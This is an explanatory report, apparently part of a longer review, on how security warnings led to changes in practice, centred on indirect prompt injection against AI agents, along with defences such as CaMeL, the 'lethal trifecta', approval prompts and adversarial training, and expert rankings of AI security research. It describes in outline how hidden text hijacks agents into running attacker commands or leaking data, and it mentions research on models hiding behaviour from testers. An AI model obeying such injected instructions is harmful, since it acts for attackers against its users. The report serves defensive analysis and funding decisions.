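| OpenAI Operator | January 2025 | Approval for purchases and emails, and a second model that watched for injections |
| Claude for Chrome | August 2025 | A trial with 1,000 users, permissions for each site, and a block on financial sites |
| ChatGPT Atlas | October 2025 | No running of code or downloading of files by the agent, pauses on sensitive sites, and an option to work without the user's logins |

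Developers had also begun to publish test results. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 injection scenarios and reported that protection reduced the attack success rate from 62% to 23%. Anthropic reported a reduction from 23.6% to 11.2% for Claude for Chrome. These rates were still high for products that could act inside a user's accounts, so both companies also required approval for some actions.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to Greshake and colleagues. OpenAI's testers had found prompt injections before the company released plugins, and Willison, Rehberger and others kept demonstrating new ones in public. The paper at least gave developers a clear description of the attack two years before agents like Operator reached ordinary users.

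Despite the warning, companies released products before prompt injection was solved. A day after OpenAI released Atlas, the company's head of security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Companies appear to have treated it as a risk to reduce after release, while competitors were releasing similar products.

Information about less prominent agents is scarce. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents by researchers at several universities, found that the developers of 25 had published no results from their own safety tests. Some developers may have tested without publishing, so the survey does not show how many agents have good defences.

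### Limiting what an agent can combine

In June 2025 Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent that has all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft even if the model obeys every hidden instruction.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to an email agent. The forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, suggests letting the agent read only messages from trusted senders, limiting which parts of the inbox it can see, or allowing it to write only to approved recipients. Some developers have also stopped agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already public, because an attack that puts stolen data into an address,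 as EchoLeak did, needs a new address.

However, many agents are useful because they combine all three abilities. An agent that handles customers' questions has to read messages from strangers, look up their orders and reply. The rule also does not cover every kind of harm, since an agent with no outside connection can still delete files. In October 2025 Meta adopted a broader version that treats changing anything the same way as communicating. Under that version, a person should supervise any agent that needs all three abilities.

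### Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data

A more ambitious design keeps hostile text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the person named in the latest meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, find the name, look up the address, send the report.
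2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the name.
3. The software that runs the program records where each value came from.
4. Before it sends anything, the software checks a rule, for example that a confidential report may go only to people who already have access to the notes.

An instruction in the notes to delete the user's files would have no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files. The notes could still contain the wrong name, so the fourth step is necessary.

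With this protection, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for testing agents, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Its models also had to process nearly three times as much text, which raises the cost of each task. Some tasks do not fit the design. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email says, the first model cannot write the program without reading the email. Someone also has to write the rules for each tool, and rules that are too strict produce constant requests for permission. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL as an available design but gives no figures on how many products use anything like it.

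### Asking a person to approve

Requiring approval before payments, deletions and messages is the simplest of the three responses, and the most common in the products above. However, Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of requests. Most of these were probably harmless, but someone who approves requests that often may stop checking them. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that approvals that people click through can create an "illusion of oversight".

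Developers can reduce permission requests by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can reach only certain files and websites. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut these requests by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. With fewer requests, people are more likely to read the remaining ones carefully.

Users can also turn approval off. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the company Manifold Security found a way for any other browser extension to take over Claude for Chrome by imitating the user's click. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high by default and critical when the user had let Claude act without asking. The attack used a false click instead of hidden text, but the same setting would also make a prompt injection worse.

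### Training models to resist

Limits on tools are necessary partly because training has not removed the flaw. Developers usually train a model on attacks that worked against it, but using more attacks does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment with two automatic attack programs and a small model, Qwen3-4B. The first program found 7,132 working attacks and the second found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. The copy trained on more attacks failed on up to 19 of the tasks, and the other failed on up to 11.

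The researchers think the first program had mostly reworded a few tricks. They built a system, PIPETTE, that rewards the attack program for finding new kinds of attack and trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the difficult tasks.

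After the training, the model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% before. CaMeL lost seven points on the same set of tasks, but it can rule out some attacks completely, while PIPETTE only makes them less likely to succeed. The test was also small, and the models were far weaker than those in commercial agents.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

In both SQL injection and prompt injection, a system treats untrusted text as a command. A parameterized query prevents SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before that text arrives.

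A language model has no such step. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the comparison could mislead developers into expecting a complete fix. It advised them to assume the model can be confused and to design systems that limit what happens when it is.

CaMeL is the closest equivalent to a parameterized query, since it also fixes the commands before the untrusted text arrives. But CaMeL is slower, needs rules, and cannot handle some of the tasks people want agents to do, whereas a parameterized query adds almost no overhead and works for nearly every database command. Both remedies also depend on each developer using them. For example, a company that builds an agent on a well-defended model can still give the agent an unrestricted email account.

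Research on prompt injection was also more valuable because nobody had a reliable defense against it in 2023, whereas programmers had a good defense against SQL injection from the start. The main designs for defending against prompt injection appeared over the next two or three years, about when companies began to sell agents that needed them.

### Managing the risk or avoiding it

Developers generally argue that they can keep the risk at an acceptable level. Google says it is prepared, citing its test attacks, rewards for outside researchers and ability to detect attacks across its services. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded about 1% of the time with a newer model, which it called a meaningful risk still. OpenAI has compared prompt injection to fraud, which people reduce without expecting to eliminate.

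The AI Now Institute, a US research group that is often critical of AI companies, advises organisations not to use agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. Two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, tested whether agents from Anthropic and OpenAI could safely check unfamiliar software for security flaws, a use that developers advertise. Text hidden in the software made the agents run the attacker's commands on the user's computer. The agents' built-in safeguards did not prevent this.

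The institute also advises against letting any agent that reads untrusted material run arbitrary code or reach important systems, which would rule out many ordinary uses of coding agents. It considers human approval insufficient because people under time pressure stop checking. One successful attack cannot prove that no safeguard will ever work, but developers largely agree with the institute's broader argument that models have no reliable way to separate instructions from data.

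The two sides differ mainly over how much remaining risk is acceptable. Even if an attack succeeds only 1% of the time, an attacker can send more than one email. If the attempts were independent, 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists a message once will often resist it again, and a company may notice the first few dozen. Still, a low success rate protects an agent much better against pranks on web pages than against someone who has chosen a particular target.

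The developers' position is reasonable for an agent that compares prices or drafts replies, because the user can undo most mistakes and few attackers would put much effort into attacking it. The institute's advice is more convincing for an agent that can change a power company's control systems, where one successful attack in thousands of attempts might be too many. An invoice agent is somewhere in between. A company could run one fairly safely, and keep most of the savings, by letting it pay only suppliers already on the company's books and sending every new account number to a clerk.

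## What decided whether a warning changed practice

Companies and regulators acted on some warnings in the six cases within weeks, and on others only after a decade or more. The table separates the cases into twelve warnings. The figures in brackets show the time since the warning, rounded to the nearest year if longer than a year.

| Warning | Date | First serious harm | First fix | Secure default or law | Who could make the change |
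|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied login cookies | 2007 | 2010 (3 years) | 2008 (1 year) | Gmail 2010 (2 years), Facebook 2013 (6 years) | Each site's owner |
| SQL injection | 1998 | 2004 (6 years) | 1998 (at once) | None that covers all programmers | Every programmer |
| Default passwords | 2010 | 2016 (6 years) | By 2010, in at least one product | California law, 2020 (10 years) | Each manufacturer |
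| General Motors cars | 2010 | None known | 2014–15 (5 years) | EU rules, 2022 (12 years) | General Motors |
| Jeep Cherokee | 2014 | None known | 2015 (9 months) | EU rules, 2022 (8 years) | Fiat Chrysler |
| Heart implants | 2008 | None known | 2017 (9 years), by a different maker | US law, 2023 (15 years) | Each manufacturer |
| Map of Amazon's cloud | 2009 | None known | 2009 (weeks) | Same change | Amazon |
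| L1TF processor flaw | 2018 | None known | 2018 (2 days) | Same change | Each cloud company |
| Public storage buckets | 2013 | February 2018 (5 years) | November 2018 (6 years) | 2023 (10 years) | Amazon |
| Quantum attacks on encryption | 1994 | None known | 2024 (30 years) | Chrome, 2024 (30 years) | NIST and browser makers |
| Adversarial examples | 2013 | None confirmed | By 2025 (12 years), in Gmail | None | Each developer |
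| Indirect prompt injection | 2023 | 2026 (3 years), probably minor | 2023 (1 month), partial | 2025 (2 years), partial | Model developers and companies that build agents |

Clear, serious harm followed four of the warnings three to six years later. The attack on Cline's users is a borderline fifth case, because it probably did little damage. The other seven warnings have no lead time to calculate.

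Some of the dates are debatable. Counting from the 2004 papers on cookies would add three years to each delay in that row. The attackers in Tunisia took passwords, not cookies. Thieves have also used the CAN bus weakness that researchers described in 2010, though not to take over a moving car.

A long delay is not always a failure. The first post-quantum standards came thirty years after the warning, but no quantum computer can yet carry out the attacks they protect against. Facebook took only six years to make HTTPS the default, but Tunisian users lost their accounts during that time.

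### One company able to fix the flaw for everyone

Amazon could hide its network map by itself, which was much easier than getting every programmer to avoid SQL injection.

*The Economics of Information Security* (Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, 2006) describes a model by the economist Hal Varian that explains this difference. If each family in a medieval city guards one stretch of the wall, the city is only as safe as the laziest family makes it. Software can depend on its most careless programmer in the same way, and adding programmers then makes it less secure. If each of 100 programmers has a 1% chance of leaving a database command open to injection, the chance that they all avoid the mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

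But a company that can act alone may still be slow. Facebook, General Motors and Amazon (with its public buckets) each controlled the product and took five to ten years to change it. HTTPS, by contrast, spread to most of the web even though millions of site owners had to adopt it. Let's Encrypt and the browser makers had made the change easy enough for them.

### Who paid for the harm

Anderson and Moore argue that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the one who suffers from the failure. Their best-known example is card fraud. US banks generally had to refund a disputed payment unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while UK banks could usually refuse by insisting that their cash machines were secure. Yet the UK banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints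 seriously and became careless.

Default passwords fit this pattern well, because Mirai did little harm to the makers or owners of the infected cameras. Similarly, Varian observed in 2000 that a person might pay $20 for antivirus software to protect their own hard disk but not to prevent an attack on Microsoft's website.

Buyers also could not tell which camera was safer. Anderson and Moore compare software to a used-car market with 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who cannot tell them apart might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so the price falls to about $1,000. A manufacturer that spends more on security has the same difficulty charging for it.

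Who bears the loss does not explain every case. General Motors would probably have faced lawsuits and lost customers if someone had crashed one of its cars remotely, but it took nearly five years to protect the cars. Companies that lose card numbers through SQL injection usually pay part of the cost, yet programmers still write code that allows it. Google turned on HTTPS in Gmail early, although its users would have suffered most of the direct harm from an attack.

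The economics may also explain why companies postpone security when it would be cheapest to add. A company building a new platform has to attract outside developers as well as customers, and security requirements make the developers' work harder. Anderson and Moore say that such companies commonly ignore security until they have won the market. By then, Facebook had thousands of outside applications to convert. Companies selling AI agents have a similar reason to connect as many tools as possible first and restrict them later.

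### Whether a remedy was ready

A usable remedy made it easier to act on the warning from the map of Amazon's cloud, but not on the warnings in three other cases. The 1998 article on SQL injection included a sound remedy, at least one manufacturer was already giving each device a different password in 2010, and Amazon could have blocked public buckets by default long before 2023.

There are also exceptions where a warning changed practice before a complete fix was available. Shor's warning did so even though no standard replacement was ready, and developers began restricting what agents could do even though they had no complete defence against prompt injection.

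The lack of a remedy matters more for deciding what to fund. Research was necessary to replace RSA and to protect heart implants, but not to change the passwords on cameras.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Several companies changed their products within days or weeks of a public demonstration or attack. Firesheep prompted GitHub and others to act, Fiat Chrysler recalled its cars three days after the Wired article, and Amazon emailed the owners of public buckets soon after the 2017 leaks.

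Statistical evidence also supports this explanation. Arora and colleagues, whose work Anderson and Moore summarise, found that vendors released fixes sooner when a flaw became public. Attacks increased too, but the number of reported flaws fell over time. These results concern flaws in finished software, so they do not show whether research done before a product exists has the same effect.

Publicity was neither necessary nor sufficient for a warning to change practice in the six cases. Governments prepared for quantum computers without an attack, and General Motors repaired its cars before the public knew which company was involved. But Graham's 2007 demonstration of cookie theft changed little, and Medtronic was still selling defibrillators with unauthenticated radio commands 11 years after researchers demonstrated the flaw.

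The fastest changes seem to have come when one company could act alone and at little cost. Public pressure probably mattered most when the company could otherwise leave others to bear the harm. These are judgements made after seeing the results, and there are too few cases to test them properly. Four yes-or-no explanations can combine in 16 ways, and the table has fewer than 16 warnings.

### The warnings people forget

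All six cases are well known, partly because some of the warnings came true. A funder who learns from famous cases may therefore overestimate how often researchers are right.

Suppose researchers issue 100 warnings and six come true. If people remember all six, but only one in 20 of the others, they will remember about five false alarms. More than half of the warnings they remember will have come true, although the real rate was 6%.

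The six cases are not all successes, since adversarial examples and heart implants have produced little or no confirmed harm. But even those warnings attracted unusual attention. People also forget warnings that worked quietly. If a company repairs a flaw before outsiders hear of it, there is no famous case to study. General Motors' repair might have gone unnoticed in this way if Wired had not reported it.

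A better test would start with a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. For example, someone could take the conference papers on attacks against machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues counted and check after ten years which attacks criminals had used and which products had changed.

### How many published flaws attackers use

Researchers already have records of this kind for individual software flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a published flaw within the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the data behind it. Of the 192,035 flaws in the main public catalogue at the end of 2022, sensors had detected attempts to exploit 12,243 (6.4%) since July 2016.

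The figure could be too low, because most of the sensors detect only attacks that someone has already programmed them to recognise. Attackers had also had little time to exploit flaws published late in 2022.

The more recent *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a much lower rate, 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the rate was still about 1.4% in mid-November, when VulnCheck had counted 1,363 exploited flaws and just over 100,000 published ones for the year.

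The 6.4% and 1.4% figures are not directly comparable. Jacobs and colleagues calculated the share of all flaws published so far that had been attacked over six and a half years. Garrity divided the 495 flaws newly listed as exploited in six months by the number published in the same six months. A flaw published in 2019 that attackers first used in 2026 would count among the 495 but not among the flaws published in those six months. Many of the newly published flaws may also be exploited later.

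VulnCheck's rate fell even though the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% compared with the previous six months, because the number of published flaws rose by 45%. The operators of Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks both numbers, refuse to divide one by the other. They point out that more organisations can now add flaws to the catalogue, which increases the published total without any change in what attackers do.

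Other counts also show exploitation rising more slowly than publication. Published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

### Why whole classes of flaw are different

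The 1.4% and 6.4% rates are for single mistakes in particular programs. Prompt injection is a class of flaw that can appear in thousands of products, so neither rate is the chance that a warning about it would come true.

Jacobs and colleagues counted 8,790 published SQL injection flaws. If attackers used only 1.4% of them, that would be about 123 flaws, and at 6.4% it would be more than 560. The original warning about SQL injection was correct even though most of these flaws may never cause harm.

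*Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given type of flaw in any 30-day period. It found that 51% of the types it covered were exploited at least 90% of the time.

Not every warning about a class of flaw is likely to come true. These types were already present in published software, but a flaw that depends on a future deployment may never have a target. Even a flaw that exists in many products may offer criminals nothing they want. Attackers have had more than a decade to use adversarial examples and seem to have found easier methods.

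Lead times also differ between published flaws and warnings about a class of flaw. Attackers who use a published flaw often start quickly. Garrity found that the median time from publication to a record of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that in November 2026 attackers began using five flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records program, within 24 hours of the flaws receiving catalogue numbers. The warnings in the table that ended in clear harm gave people at least three years' notice. Companies need to repair published flaws quickly, but a warning about a class of flaw may leave them time to change the design.

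### When repair is the bottleneck

More warnings help only if someone can act on them. Anthropic has tested this on a large scale since April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to find flaws in important software. Many of these flaws are in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Small teams or volunteers, known as maintainers, look after many such programs.

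By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, so maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic's dashboard shows patches for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). This figure is higher because it includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report (KIberblick, 2026, *Glasswing*).

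VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 possible flaws to its total, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. Many of the reports were new, so maintainers had little time to respond. The figures also leave out flaws that Anthropic's partners find and repair in their own products.

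VulnCheck also treats the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry marked as a duplicate describes the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings.

Maintainers have to check reports before they can repair anything. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws Anthropic had found, and Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 reports without that review. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 reports from Anthropic when Poireault wrote. Nineteen were not security flaws, and the other six were minor.

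Extra reports can reduce the number of repairs. Suppose a maintainer has 40 hours a month and needs half an hour to check each report and three hours to fix each real flaw. With 20 reports, checking takes 10 hours and leaves time for 10 repairs. With 50 reports, checking takes 25 hours and leaves time for only five. These numbers are illustrative, but because checking reports leaves less time for fixing flaws, a funder should count repairs as well as discoveries.

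A patch also has no effect until people install it. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports Verizon's finding that organisations had completely fixed only about a quarter of the flaws they had detected from the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Organisations had unusually good reasons to fix these flaws.

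Researchers have long disagreed about whether searching for more flaws is worthwhile. Eric Rescorla argued that removing one flaw does little good if a program has many others, unless attackers would probably have found the same one. Andy Ozment then found that people tended to rediscover the same flaws in FreeBSD, a free operating system.

AI strengthens Ozment's side of the argument, because when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as a reason to publish flaws sooner. From January 2027, the company will generally give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw and 45 days for others, instead of 90. It accepts that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, and plans to send a patch or temporary protection with its reports where possible.

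Some organisations are trying to use their limited repair time better. Since October 2026, the curl project has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people can help. In June, the US government told its agencies to set repair deadlines according to whether a system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. The same program can therefore have different deadlines depending on where it runs.

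These measures still deal with flaws one at a time, whereas a safe database framework, or a rule that a clerk must approve new payees, can stop many attacks at once, including ones no researcher has tested. Where maintainers are already overloaded, a warning that leads to a safer default is probably more useful than another thousand reports.

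## How experts and funders rank AI security research now

Funders choosing between AI security projects can consult several recent expert rankings. In a 2025 survey, specialists favoured tests for dangerous abilities and tools for monitoring AI agents. A 2026 agenda ranked a national deterrence strategy first for importance and a hub of shared resources first for cost-effectiveness. Both scoring methods give lower scores to important work that needs a lot of money or effort. Neither group told its experts which future deployments to assume, so the scores are hard to apply to flaws whose harm depends on those deployments.

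### The 2025 survey

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate technical research on making AI reliable and secure. They divided the field into 105 areas, and respondents rated only areas they knew. Respondents gave each area a score from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed with two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
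- Tractability: about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the averages:

promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. They left out 29 areas that had too few ratings and ranked the other 76. These are the top five, with three others that concern agents:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
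|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Testing models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
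| 8 | Security where several agents interact | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6–7 |
| 20 | Testing whether particular tools are safe to give agents | 4.11 | 3.89 | 15.99 | 9 |
| 51 | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 4 |

Research on agents did well, but defences against prompt injection ranked 51st. Respondents may have doubted that another $10 million would help. They may also have been thinking of chatbots that produce offensive text, since the area combined prompt injection with jailbreaks. With only four raters, the low score could also be due to chance.

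The importance statement did not describe a deployment, so respondents had to imagine one. If each of the invoice agents described earlier lost $1 a day, a million of them would take about 27 years to lose $10 billion, but 100 million would take 100 days. Two experts who agree about the flaw could score it very differently because they expect different numbers of agents.

### How the score treats difficult work

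O'Brien and colleagues say that eight areas were highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, although their table lists nine:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank by promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Securing the supply chain for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
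| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Protecting weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Finding out what a model knows but does not reveal | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
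| Using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones safely | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |

Access control tied for third in importance but ranked 44th in promise, with a score of 4.75 × 2.75 = 13.06. Research on testing which values a model holds was rated a full point less important but easier to advance, so it ranked 21st in promise, with a score of 3.75 × 4.25 = 15.94.

Multiplying the scores favours areas whose two scores are similar. Two 4s make 16, while a 5 and a 3 make 15, although both pairs add up to 8. If O'Brien and colleagues had added the scores, access control would have ranked joint 36th. Most of its fall therefore comes from counting tractability at all, and multiplying lowers it another eight places.

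The ranking is reasonable for a funder with $10 million and two years. It is much less useful for a government that could spend $100 million over a decade, because nobody asked the experts what that would achieve. A defence that takes five years to develop has to be started early, even though it may show little progress after two. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this and recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for infrastructure security.

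The exact ranks also depend on very few people's ratings. If one of the four people who rated access control had scored its tractability one point higher, its promise score would have risen to 14.25 and its rank from 44th to 34th. The ratings for monitoring agents are more reliable because nine people gave them and mostly agreed. Experts disagreed much more about data centre security and several kinds of hardware protection.

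About one in ten of the 515 researchers invited took part. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had published in the listed areas, so many respondents were probably rating their own field. Of the 53 respondents, 52 scored at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. This may mean that good opportunities are common, but researchers also tend to choose fields they consider important and promising.

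### The 2026 agenda

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers government policy and cooperation between companies as well as technical research. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and RAND, a US research institute, led the work. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added to a list of possible projects and rated the importance of each. Seven other experts estimated how much effort the projects would take, and two researchers counted existing work on the same problems. The final list had 68 projects.

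The score for value was:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

Effort includes difficulty and coordination as well as money. Adding 1 counts the proposed project itself, so the formula divides the credit equally among everyone working on the problem.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | Hub for security tools and guidance |
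| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for expert test attacks |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management framework for agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how AI could attack the systems it runs on |

Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, but Gekker and colleagues listed them only under importance, where they ranked seventh. According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), the most cost-effective projects are shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important ones tend to need governments, other large institutions or deep technical research.

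The two lists can diverge widely. Permission frameworks, the rules and software that control what an agent may do and when it needs approval, scored 46.00 for importance and 0.03 for cost-effectiveness, while the resource hub scored 8.75 and 2.29. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which is about 1,500 for the frameworks and about 4 for the hub. Gekker and colleagues say the count of existing projects had the least influence on the results, so most of this difference probably comes from effort.

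The formula has no term for time. A permission framework may be cheaper to introduce before thousands of companies have built agents without one, but that doesn't raise its score. Gekker and colleagues write elsewhere in the agenda that early contributions to agent permissions could be particularly valuable. They also suggest smaller projects, such as building prototypes of agents that make financial transactions and cataloguing failures in the permission systems companies already use. A funder could support one of these without paying for the whole framework.

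The experts ranked projects "given the current threat landscape", so they probably had less reason to consider agents that nobody had built. Projects on agents still ranked well, partly because companies were already giving agents access to real systems by early 2026.

The importance scores are sensitive to a few enthusiastic ratings. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. In a group of 14, one expert who changes a 4 to a 5 raises the average by about 6.4 points. The first and fifth projects were only 5.9 points apart, so that change alone could move the fifth project to first.

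Some of the people behind the agenda could profit from it. Irregular sells test attacks and audits, and one co-author helped found a company that sells tools for monitoring agents. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether these financial interests had influenced the recommendations. The workshop experts supplied the importance scores, but Irregular's researchers helped design the workshop. A funder should look for independent support before paying for standards that would bring business to the company that proposed them.

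### Preparing for agents that attackers have not built

*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) deals more directly with future systems but does not rank its proposals. It came out of a workshop organised by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. It labels each task as an open problem, a research need, an engineering need or a communication need. These labels help funders avoid paying for research when the remedy is already known, as it was for default passwords.

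They describe defending against malicious agents as a "chicken and egg problem", because defenders cannot easily design or test detectors for agents that nobody has fully built. They suggest building prototype attack agents in an isolated environment, recording how they use tools, and developing detectors from the recordings. They acknowledge that real attackers' agents may behave too differently from the prototypes for this to work well. The road-sign attacks had a similar problem when researchers tried them on commercial cars.

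The workshop participants also strongly recommended a shared test environment that resembles the places where agents will work, such as company networks, phones or a power grid. Researchers could then study an agent with realistic tools before any company relied on it. The environment would be difficult to build because realistic models of systems like power grid controls are hard to obtain. It would also need regular updates because agent designs change quickly.

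Nichols and colleagues observe that organisations often pay for defences only after real attacks increase, because a threat that exists only in academic papers is less persuasive. A shared environment might also help with this, since a company may find it harder to dismiss an attack on a realistic copy of its own network.

### Forecasts to 2030

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to estimate harm from 24 risks over the five years to September 2030, rather than to rank research. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because it was short enough to judge from current trends but long enough to include sudden changes in what AI can do or how people use it. The question therefore included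 future deployments, but each expert had to decide which were likely.

The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Security flaws in AI systems were not among them. The cyberattack category covers people who use AI as a weapon, while attacks on AI systems belong to a separate category. A hijacked agent that empties bank accounts could fit either category or count as fraud, so the ranking may understate how much harm depends on security flaws.

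The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, by 2030. That forecast assumed that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Assuming no further precautions, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance. Taken literally, the second forecast means that at least 2.1 of the risks would be expected to cause catastrophes by September 2030 (18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05).

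If none does, the panel was probably too pessimistic, although the risks are connected and may tend to occur together or not at all. Saeri and colleagues chose participants for their knowledge of AI risks, not their forecasting record, and note that such experts often consider extreme outcomes more likely than skilled forecasters do. They also did not ask how easy each risk would be to reduce, so funders cannot choose projects from the results alone.

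### What funders are paying for

Some funders already support research on agents that companies do not yet use widely. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had given $25 million for testing agents on "consequential real-world tasks". Researchers can run such tests before companies give agents the same work. The tests mainly measure ability, but they can show which deployments are becoming practical, and so which flaws may soon matter more.

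In a call for proposals that closed in April 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend another $40 million on 21 research areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour from the people testing them. An equal split would give each area about $1.9 million, less than a fifth of the $10 million in O'Brien's tractability question. An expert who thinks $10 million would produce real progress might not expect it from $1.9 million.

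Governments have also paid for related work. The UK's AI Security Institute announced the £15 million Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on keeping advanced AI under control. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, has spent millions of dollars over six years on detecting poisoned models. According to Nichols and colleagues, it has had some success, but researchers have not extended its methods to the most advanced models. Early funding can therefore help protect one generation of AI without protecting the next.

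DARPA, the US military's research agency, tied some of its funding to actual use. Its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, offered nearly $30 million in prizes for programs that find and repair software flaws. DARPA then offered $1.4 million more to help teams apply their programs to software that critical infrastructure depends on. The competition used AI to protect other software, but a funder could reward defences for agents in the same way.

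*The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* describes three steps from an idea to a working defence. A policy organisation proposes a solution, a technical organisation turns it into something usable, and companies adopt it through sales, standards, open-source software or regulation. Policy organisations usually stop after the first step, so a funder who pays only for that step may get no defences.

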